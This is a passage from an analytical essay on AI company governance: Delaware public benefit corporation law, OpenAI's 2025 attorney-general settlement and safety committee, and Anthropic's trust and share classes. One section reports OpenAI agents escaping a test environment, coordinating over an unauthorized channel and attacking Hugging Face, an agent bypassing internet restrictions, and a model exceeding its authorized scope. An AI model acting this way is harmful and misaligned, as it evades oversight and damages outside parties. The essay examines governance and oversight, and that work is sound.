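So the law permits either decision. The release could be harder to defend if one of the directors owned a business that stood to profit from an early launch, because that director would not be disinterested. It could also be harder to defend if the board had refused to read the safety report, because the board might then not count as informed. Directors have to consider the important information that is reasonably available to them, and ignoring an available report could amount to gross negligence, which in Delaware means conduct close to recklessness.

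If the chief executive had hidden the report, the directors would probably still be informed in the legal sense, because they could not reasonably have obtained a report they didn't know existed. The safe harbor in section 365(b) covers only directors, so it would not protect the chief executive's conduct as an officer. But by then the model would already be on the market. OpenAI's former directors complained in 2023 about this kind of dependence on a chief executive's candor, and the PBC form does not reduce it.

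Extreme caution might expose directors to more legal risk than a delay would. If a board permanently deleted a model worth $10 billion purely to protect the public, it could face the argument that the company had received nothing in return. The directors would answer that protecting the public is part of the company's purpose. That seems the better reading of a statute that requires directors to balance interests, but the MPower case did not test it.

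### What directors stand to lose

Even if a stockholder could prove that a board had failed to balance the three interests, they would struggle to collect any money from the directors. The usual charter clause on damages, which section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law allows, protects directors from damages for carelessness but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty for this purpose unless the director has a conflict of interest, though ignoring a statutory duty might otherwise seem like bad faith. The same rule makes it easier for the company to pay the directors' legal costs.

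A director's ownership of the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest, unless it would also do so at an ordinary corporation. A director with $100 million in shares can therefore vote on whether to release a model that would double the value of those shares. OpenAI's 2019 structure was stricter, because its independent directors could hold no financial interest in the business.

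The protection in section 365(c) applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides", so founders could write a charter that makes a failure to balance the required interests count as disloyalty. Directors who ignored safety would then risk paying damages themselves. This would be a simple way for an AI company to make its promises more credible, but good directors might be reluctant to serve on those terms, and those who did might become too cautious about ordinary business risks.

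### Who can sue

Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person benefits from the company's public purpose or is affected by its conduct.

Even most stockholders can't bring this claim. OpenCasebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* notes that the general rule on suits brought on a corporation's behalf sets no minimum holding, so in an ordinary corporation a single share can be enough. But for suits over how a PBC's directors balance competing interests, Section 367 requires the stockholders who sue to own at least 2 percent of the shares between them.

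Two percent of the stock may not be worth much at a small company, and the MPower stockholders had nearly 30 percent between them. At OpenAI, 2 percent was worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. It would be worth $28 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking by September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation holds about a quarter of the stock and Microsoft about 27 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, so either could sue alone. Employees and smaller investors would have to combine their shares.

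Once a company lists its shares on a national stock exchange, the threshold falls to 2 percent of its stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company worth $852 billion, $2 million is about one part in 426,000. One wealthy stockholder could meet that threshold alone, as could 200 people with $10,000 of stock each. To sue on the company's behalf, they must also have owned stock when the board made the decision.

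A listing would therefore make it easier to sue, both for people who care more about safety than returns and for investors who think the board is too careful. Both groups would still face the safe harbor, so the lower threshold would probably lead to more lawsuits but few victories. Even unsuccessful lawsuits can matter if they force a company to hand over documents or explain itself in public.

### Reporting and leaving

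A PBC must send its stockholders a statement at least once every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Under section 366, the statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so an AI developer could measure safety by the number of research papers it publishes and report success in a year when its models became more dangerous.

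The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. The statute also sets no penalty for a late or empty statement. But the 2 percent threshold applies only to suits over the balance, so a small stockholder could presumably sue for a missing statement. A statement can also help a later lawsuit. If it omits a danger that employees had raised, stockholders have a reason to ask for the board's records, a step the MPower stockholders failed to take.

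A company can also stop being a PBC. The current statute requires no special vote for this, only a board resolution and a majority of the stock, as for other charter changes. Delaware used to be stricter. The Delaware General Assembly's original legislation gave stockholders *appraisal rights* over certain charter changes connected with PBC status, so those who objected could have a court set a fair price for their shares and make the company pay it. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on the votes and appraisal rights for such changes. The legislature has since replaced that section with a rule about mergers with nonprofits.

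Shareholders' power to drop public benefit status matters most where one person controls the votes. Elon Musk's xAI was a Nevada public benefit corporation but gave up that status. Founders who want to prevent this can write a higher voting threshold into the charter or give someone a veto, like the one the OpenAI Foundation has over changes to OpenAI Group's mission.

### Is the form worth having?

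Critics think PBCs promise far more than they deliver. The law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon studied the purposes in the charters of leading PBCs and concluded that most were too vague to have much legal effect. OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity is open to the same criticism. Almost any product benefits someone, and the company can argue that it needs each product's revenue to pay for the next one.

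Others doubt that directors would use their freedom even if the purpose were clear. Fried and Reiter cite the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who argue that directors put share value first because investors appoint them and their pay often depends on the share price. A duty to balance changes neither incentive. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the board, which at least removes the first incentive.

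Defenders of the form value the freedom it gives directors. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a center on corporate governance at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a PBC is "a clear and durable vehicle" for goals beyond profit, and that he liked seeing OpenAI use it. He is right about clarity, because directors no longer have to pretend that every act of caution will be profitable. The form's durability is more doubtful when holders of a majority of the stock can vote to abandon it.

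*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that Hart and Zingales trace amoral drift partly to directors' mistaken belief that the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value. The clarity of a PBC's charter may be more useful than it seems, because it corrects that belief in writing. A lawyer who tells a PBC's board that it must release a profitable model is mistaken.

OpenAI's 2023 board dispute suggests that a cautious board rarely lacks legal permission to act. The nonprofit's directors had more legal freedom than the board of any public benefit corporation (PBC), yet they reinstated Sam Altman days after firing him, under pressure from employees and Microsoft. A PBC's directors would face the same pressure with a weaker legal position.

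Being a PBC most clearly affects a board's decisions when the company is for sale. One bidder might offer $500 billion for an AI developer and plan to close its safety team, while another offers $450 billion and promises to keep it. If an ordinary corporation's board has decided to sell for cash, *Revlon* pushes it toward the higher bid. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in a 2014 article that a PBC's board could choose the more responsible buyer, and Cook quoted him in reaching the same view of the law.

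This freedom could also protect directors who sell carelessly or favor a friend. Frederick Alexander, a Delaware lawyer and prominent advocate of the form, and his co-authors suggested a remedy in another 2014 article that Cook cites. Courts could check whether the board made a reasonable effort to get the most total value from the sale, and then defer to how it divided that value between stockholders and the public. In the example, the directors would have to show that they had bargained hard with both bidders, but they could still give up $50 billion to keep the safety team. The board could turn down the higher bid on its own, but it would need the stockholders' agreement to accept the lower one, because a merger ordinarily requires their vote.

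## What did two attorneys general add to OpenAI's charter in 2025, and has it constrained the company?

A public benefit corporation's directors may weigh safety against profit more or less as they like. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California limited that freedom at OpenAI by having the company write into its charter that directors must ignore profit when they decide on safety and security. They also kept the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control. In return, they did not oppose the company's restructuring. The two states could not have demanded this from OpenAI's main competitors, which, unlike OpenAI, did not begin as charities.

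### The law of charitable assets

A charity has no owners. Donors give it money for a stated purpose, and its directors must use everything it holds for that purpose, including any control it has over other companies. The people a charity is supposed to benefit are usually too numerous and too loosely connected to it to enforce this duty themselves, so the state attorney general acts for them. Delaware's attorney general represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to Delaware News.

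Delaware had this power because the original nonprofit incorporated there, and California had it because its charity statute covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there. Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta started as for-profit companies. Such a company can name a public benefit in its charter, as Anthropic does, but that doesn't turn its property into charitable assets. An attorney general can enforce ordinary laws against it but has no general right to ask whether a new ownership structure serves its mission.

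Much of the dispute over OpenAI was about what its charitable asset was. If it was only money, the nonprofit could give up control for a fair price and spend the proceeds on good causes. Opponents thought the control itself was the asset, so even a very good price would not have been enough. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* pointed out that the nonprofit's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, not to build it, and argued that giving up control over how AGI is developed would threaten that purpose.

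A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations also petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had plainly functioned as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, and urged both attorneys general to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

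### From the plan of December 2024 to the settlement

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024, after news broke that OpenAI wanted to convert to a for-profit company. The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised from investors late that year would become debt unless it moved to a more traditional structure without profit caps, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

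Under the plan that OpenAI announced in December 2024, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) notes that the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority stockholder. Press reports put its planned stake at about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 percent of the company. The attorneys general would have lost nearly all their influence over the business, because they supervise the business only through the charity that controls it.

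In May 2025, OpenAI retreated and said that the nonprofit would stay in control, though it kept the plan to abolish the profit caps. Fried and Reiter report that a notice to employees credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) writes that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the states.

Even under nonprofit control, the new corporation's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless its charter imposed one, as Not For Private Gain told the attorneys general that month. The final charter imposes that duty, but only on safety and security issues.

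California signed its memorandum with OpenAI on October 27, and Delaware issued a "statement of no objection" the next day. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said he had secured concessions that ensure "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps. It received 26 percent of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, or right to more shares later. Jennings had hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal, and California agreed not to object on the assumption that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI has not fully disclosed the old caps or the warrant's terms. The nonprofit also lost its claim to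 govern AGI. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit and excluded it from Microsoft's license, but the new arrangement did neither.

Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI can now buy computing elsewhere, so Microsoft probably has less power to cut it off than it had during the 2023 crisis. But a contract of that size still leaves the two companies much to negotiate over.

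### Who can appoint and remove directors

The Foundation's Class N stock gives it the power to appoint every director of OpenAI Group for as long as it keeps that stock. The Foundation can also remove directors, and so can the other stockholders. As Fried and Reiter read the charter, removal by the other stockholders requires the holders of two-thirds of the voting power outside the Foundation and is limited to a third of the board in any 12 months.

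In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI Group, and employees and other investors held 47 percent. Removal would take two-thirds of their combined 74 percent, or 49.3 percent of all shares. If each share carries one vote, employees and other investors were just short of that without Microsoft, so Microsoft could block any removal.

That may no longer be true, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3 percent if all the money bought new shares. By the same arithmetic, Microsoft's stake fell to about 23.1 percent if it bought none of the new shares. Everyone else would then hold 54.6 percent, slightly more than the 51.8 percent now needed.

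The 2025 *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* describes the vote differently, as requiring two-thirds of all shares, including the Foundation's. On that reading, Microsoft can still block a removal.

| | October 2025 | After March 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 26% | 22.3% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.1% |
| All other holders | 47% | 54.6% |
| Votes needed, if the Foundation's shares don't count | 49.3% | 51.8% |
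| Votes needed, if they do count | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Fried and Reiter think investors' right to remove directors has little practical force, because the Foundation chooses the replacement and could pick someone with the same views. Removal could still be unpleasant for a director who had angered investors by delaying a model. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI Group had nine directors, so investors who could gather the votes might remove three of them in a year.

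### What the safety clause and the safety committee can do

The charter says that on safety and security issues the board "must solely consider the Mission", not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. It also protects directors from liability for obeying this rule or helping others obey it.

Suppose, as before, that a safety team wants to delay a model that would earn $1 billion in six months. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would weigh that money against the danger, but OpenAI's directors must ignore it. An investor who sued over the delay would be even less likely to win than at an ordinary public benefit corporation.

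The clause is much weaker against directors who want to release the model. They could argue that millions of people would benefit from it sooner, which concerns the mission rather than profit. A court would then have to decide what the directors had actually considered. The clause also applies only to "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets those words. Under the memorandum, those issues include everything the safety committee decides, but not, for example, the company's lobbying. A military contract might or might not be covered.

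The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so OpenAI Group cannot abolish it. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

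The committee's full powers are harder to establish because they depend on a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, neither of which is public. California receives the contract and any important amendments to it. The committee has approval rights over the company's "actions relating to safety and security", which could include decisions about training, but the only step the memorandum expressly mentions is halting a release.

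### What the states can do about a breach

The California Attorney General must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a significant cut in its Class N rights or a move out of California. The state can hire experts to study the proposal and bill the Foundation for the cost. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI Group must publish an annual report on its mission.

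This gives an attorney general advance warning but no veto, so one who objects still has to go to court. The memorandum sends disputes to a San Francisco court but sets no fines, so the state would probably ask for an order to comply. It could also argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties as directors of a charity, for example by keeping someone who neglected safety on OpenAI Group's board. The agreement has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone.

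Fried and Reiter suggest the states might halt the new structure if OpenAI broke its terms. That threat was most credible before the deal closed. Investors have since put in more than $100 billion, and a judge would hesitate to undo a structure so many people have relied on.

Both states' conditions cite the OpenAI Charter of 2018 as the source of the principles that OpenAI Group will use to carry out its mission. Those principles include a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI. But OpenAI did not put that promise in its corporate charter. Not For Private Gain thinks it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

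### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to enforce the nonprofit's mission himself. He claimed in his lawsuit that Sam Altman and others had betrayed it in pursuit of profit. A jury rejected the suit on May 18, 2026.

The verdict does not settle what the two states may do. They act for the public, not for Musk, and California's memorandum says it does not determine either side's rights in other litigation. The trial still helped outsiders, because Taylor and Kolter had to testify under oath about how the new structure worked.

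### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Fried and Reiter quote OpenAI's explanation that the overlap helps the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoids "fragmented governance". The company has a point, because directors who attend both boards' meetings know what the business is doing, and the board that dismissed Altman in 2023 suffered from its distance from the company.

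But the overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's power to remove directors. If OpenAI Group's board neglected safety, most of the people deciding whether to remove its directors would be those same directors. The states' main remedy is annual training, provided by OpenAI Group's own compliance officer with outside lawyers, on the duties that directors owe to each board. OpenAI did not reply when the news site CalMatters asked what would keep the Foundation independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

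The states also required OpenAI to add, within a year, at least one more director who serves only the nonprofit. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls this the bare minimum. The appointment did meet the requirement, and Christiano's expertise suits the Foundation's job of overseeing safety. But he and Kolter have only two of 11 votes.

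Critics also worry about directors' outside business. Not For Private Gain counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Taylor, whose company builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major customer. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. An important customer may well want OpenAI's models to be safe, but it also has interests besides the mission, such as getting the models soon and at a good price.

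Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, that the restructuring left the nonprofit's directors almost as powerful as before and still able to harm investors and the mission together. They emphasize that the same people still run both organizations. Not For Private Gain calls the same change a significant downgrade, emphasizing that the nonprofit used to manage the business directly and now has narrower legal powers. If the same people stopped running both organizations, the Foundation would have to rely on those narrower powers, and "significant downgrade" would become a more accurate description.

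### Has the safety committee stopped anything?

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is the best evidence that the settlement has had some effect, since a committee with no influence would not have delayed any releases. It's hard to say how much influence the committee has without knowing which models it delayed, for how long and why. The lack of resistance may mean that executives respect the committee, or that the delays did them little harm.

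A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had been communicating through a channel that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to intervene. On June 27 they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 agents crashed an internal server, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

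When Not For Private Gain reported on the attack in September, it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation. The campaign thinks the company may have broken the safety clause, but the attack alone is weak evidence for that. The clause governs what directors consider, but staff made most of the known decisions before the attack, and they could have made the same mistakes without any thought of profit.

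The attack does show a limit of the committee's clearest power, which is to halt a release, because the agents did their damage during testing, before any release. To prevent such an attack, the committee would have needed prompt reports from inside the company and the authority to stop an evaluation.

It would also have needed people to read those reports. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety". The Foundation has little excuse for a shortage of staff, because OpenAI Group must give it, free of charge, the personnel and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

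OpenAI slowed down several times after the attack. In August it announced that many training and evaluation jobs for its Astra models would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements, and it restarted its largest training run on August 28. In September it paused more work after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

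These decisions probably cost OpenAI money, and they are the kind that directors who put the mission first should make. But executives can pause training without any special charter, perhaps to avoid lawsuits, regulation or another embarrassing attack. The settlement constrained the company if the committee ordered a pause that executives opposed, but a pause that executives chose on their own and merely reported to the committee is little evidence of the committee's power.

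The committee also had no settled standard for a model as dangerous as Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, left the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities to a later update. The company had promised that update but not finished it when it classified Astra as critical for cyberattacks in September. The committee can act without a written standard, but its members could resist pressure more easily if they had one to point to.

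The Foundation's finances may push in the other direction. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation holds a warrant that will give it significant additional equity if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. From the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a tenfold rise would value the company at roughly $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares. OpenAI says the warrant ties the Foundation's resources to the company's long-term value. Not For Private Gain warns that it could bias the committee toward speed. The warrant also gives the Foundation some reason to be careful, because a disaster during those 15 years could destroy its value.

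### The missing word "safely"

In its 2023 mission statement, OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The nonprofit left out "safely" in its tax filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025. A scholar of nonprofit accountability noticed the change and called it a significant shift in an article that Mint published. On its website, the OpenAI Foundation now states its mission as ensuring that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

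A charity's legal purpose comes from its certificate of incorporation, not its tax filings. The passage that Not For Private Gain quoted from the nonprofit's certificate before the restructuring didn't contain the word either. OpenAI Group's charter mentions safe development only as something the company "may" support.

The omission could still matter because the safety clause requires directors to consider only the mission, which does not mention safety. A cautious director can argue that dangerous AI does not benefit humanity, and the attorneys general would surely agree, but nobody would need to make that argument if the mission included the word "safely".

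The mission also governs what the Foundation does with its money. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year it created its for-profit arm, and it gave away only $7.6 million in 2024. It has since promised $25 billion without a timetable, and in March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion within a year.

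Not For Private Gain estimates that its stake was worth about $190 billion at that month's valuation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cites a lower figure from The New York Times, which may use a different valuation date. $1 billion is less than 1 percent of either figure. A private foundation would have to pay out about 5 percent, although much of this charity's wealth is in shares that it can't easily sell.

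Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who studies nonprofits, thinks people focus too much on the money. He told WTOP News that an equally important question is whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as its founders envisioned. If he is right, the Foundation could make excellent grants and still fail at its main job.

### Preparing for a stock listing

In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. Vince was to chair the audit committee. Both banks are OpenAI customers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* links the appointments to preparations for selling shares to the public. In August OpenAI's finance chief told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

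A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because its right to appoint directors comes from its Class N stock, not the size of its stake. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's approval to create most other kinds of stock that can vote for directors. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that these rights and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing.

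Investors who put in money in late 2024 made it conditional on a new structure, and buyers in a large share offering could ask for weaker Class N rights or a narrower safety clause. The Foundation's board could refuse. If it were willing to give up the rights, California would have 21 days' notice to decide whether to go to court.

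## How much control does Anthropic's trust have over the company?

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general could make it keep a body like the OpenAI Foundation in control. Its founders voluntarily created one, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023. The trust holds a single share that lets it elect most of the company's directors. But the trustees can't run Anthropic themselves, and they need a committee's consent to fill the seat that gives them a majority. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the founders have controlled most of the votes on almost everything else stockholders decide.

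### The design of 2023

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and knew the weaknesses of its structure. According to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, they gave Anthropic a conventional board with duties to stockholders and let the trust choose some of the directors. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with the company while it was designing the trust, said Anthropic's leaders "don't want their company to fall apart".

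The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock offering, the trust is supposed to help ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". Its trustees are supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

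The trustees' power is indirect. If they thought Anthropic was neglecting its computer security, they could elect a director who knew the subject or remove one who ignored it, but they couldn't order the board to hire more security staff. Directors the trust elects also have the same duties as every other director of a public benefit corporation, including the duty to consider stockholders' financial interests.

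In late 2023, the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and the company expected that number to rise to three. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. For more than two years after Anthropic created the trust, the rest of the board could outvote the trust's directors. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston later answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

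Even a majority of the board gave the trust only limited control. The best-known limit was the failsafe, which Fried and Reiter describe as a power for a supermajority of stockholders to end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Anthropic has not published all the details.

Under another rule reported before the offering, certain matters needed the support of 61 percent of the directors or of one particular director whom investors elected. On a board of seven, 61 percent meant five votes. The trust elected four directors, so they needed at least one other director's vote to decide those matters. It is unclear whether the rule remained in force after the offering.

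### Five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and amended it in November. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and trading began on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A stock offering formally closes when buyers pay for and receive their shares, usually within a few days of pricing.

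The company now has five classes of common stock, and public investors can buy only Class A.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors outside Class T | No |
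| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

Founder LLC, a limited liability company, has seven members, all Anthropic co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four control 50.1 percent of Anthropic's general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the members can't reach a majority, which could happen if six remained and split evenly, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A stockholders. A founder can lose membership by quitting the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders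 to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

The founders' votes no longer depend on how much of the company they own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, counting some stock options and other rights. The seven holdings together come to roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Issuing new stock doesn't dilute the Class F share, and the founders would keep control of it even after donating 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, as each has pledged to do. At the offering price, Dario Amodei's holding was worth about $20 billion, so keeping the pledge would leave him with about $4 billion.

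The founders can now decide by themselves whether a merger or a charter change gets the stockholder majority it ordinarily needs. Such changes ordinarily also need a board resolution, which the founders can't pass alone because they and the other general stockholders elect only three of the seven directors. If Anthropic's charter follows Delaware's usual rules, the founders couldn't give up the company's status as a public benefit corporation without the vote of at least one director elected by the trust.

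### The seventh director

Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust directly elects three of the company's seven directors and the general stockholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can neither appoint nor remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control. Most accounts of the prospectus count this seat as the trust's, giving it four directors and what sounds like firm control.

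Suppose the trustees nominate a researcher who wants much longer safety tests before each release. If the committee objects, the trustees must find someone else or leave the seat empty, which could leave the board split three to three. They would probably choose someone both sides can accept. That director might be very good at the job, but would be less likely than the other three to side with the trustees in a serious conflict with the founders.

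Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board nominees. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. That committee limits the trust's power over the board.

Having a seventh director whom both sides trust reduces the risk of a sudden break like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when a few directors with no stake in the business came close to destroying it within a week. But it also makes it harder for the trustees to act quickly if they discover that management has hidden something dangerous.

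### Who can overrule the trustees now

In May 2026, Fried and Reiter treated the failsafe as protection for investors. The offering seems to have transferred much of that protection to the people who run the company. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees' votes presumably come from the Class E stock, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity.

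Some form of failsafe therefore seems to have survived, but it is unclear what majority it requires or whether public stockholders have any part in it. If they do, they probably can't use it without the founders. Suppose it took 75 percent of all votes and the Class F share counted. The founders would need about half of the remaining votes, while all other stockholders combined would have only 49.9 percent of the total.

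Before the offering, large investors who thought the trustees too cautious could have tried to assemble a supermajority against them. Since the offering, the trustees have been safer from investors but more vulnerable to the founders and staff, whom they are supposed to oversee.

Tying employees' votes to charitable pledges should weaken the financial motive to overrule a cautious board, since employees gain less from a higher share price if they are giving the shares away. Some of the motive remains, because a donor may want the gift to be as large as possible, and an employee who has pledged half of their shares still owns the other half. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman in 2023, probably not only for money, so Anthropic's staff might also back a popular chief executive against trustees they had never met.

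### Dismissing the chief executive or stopping a release

An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)". The prospectus doesn't give the trust that power either, according to NDTV Profit. But the board can dismiss a chief executive, and the trustees can try to assemble a board that would do so.

The trustees could start by replacing any of their three directors who disagreed with them. If the seventh director supported the dismissal, they would have four votes out of seven, which is normally enough. If the seventh director opposed it, they would have only three votes and couldn't replace that director without the nominating committee. Four votes would not be enough if the 61 percent rule still exists and covers such a decision.

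Dario Amodei might keep a good deal of power if the board dismissed him. His board seat comes from the Class F and Class A votes, so the trustees can't take it from him. He might also keep his vote in Founder LLC if he was dismissed without "cause". His co-founders could then use their 50.1 percent to oppose the new management, and perhaps join the employees in overruling the trust. A new chief executive would need at least some of the founders' cooperation.

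To stop a release, the trustees would likewise have to elect directors who would vote against it. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, it belongs to the company's own board, which could presumably change its membership or duties. It's unclear whether the committee can halt a release without a vote of the full board.

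None of these powers is much use to trustees who don't know what is happening inside the company. They aren't directors, so they don't automatically see what the board sees. *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, describes a right to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but it gives no clear source for the claim. As a stockholder, the trust can also ask for company records under Delaware law if it has a proper purpose. But the trustees would have to suspect a problem before they knew which records to ask for. A director who promptly told them about a worrying test result would probably help them more than any formal right.

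It is unclear whether the trustees have ever opposed management. They might, for example, tell the founders in private that they will replace a director unless the company delays a model, and nobody outside would hear of it. Their public appointments are weak evidence either way. Anthropic welcomed Narasimhan's arrival, but both independent and compliant trustees could appoint a director whom management likes. If the trust elected a director over the founders' objections, that would be much better evidence of independence.

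### Who the trustees are

In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. By October 2026 one seat was vacant, and none of the four remaining trustees had made a career in AI safety research. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

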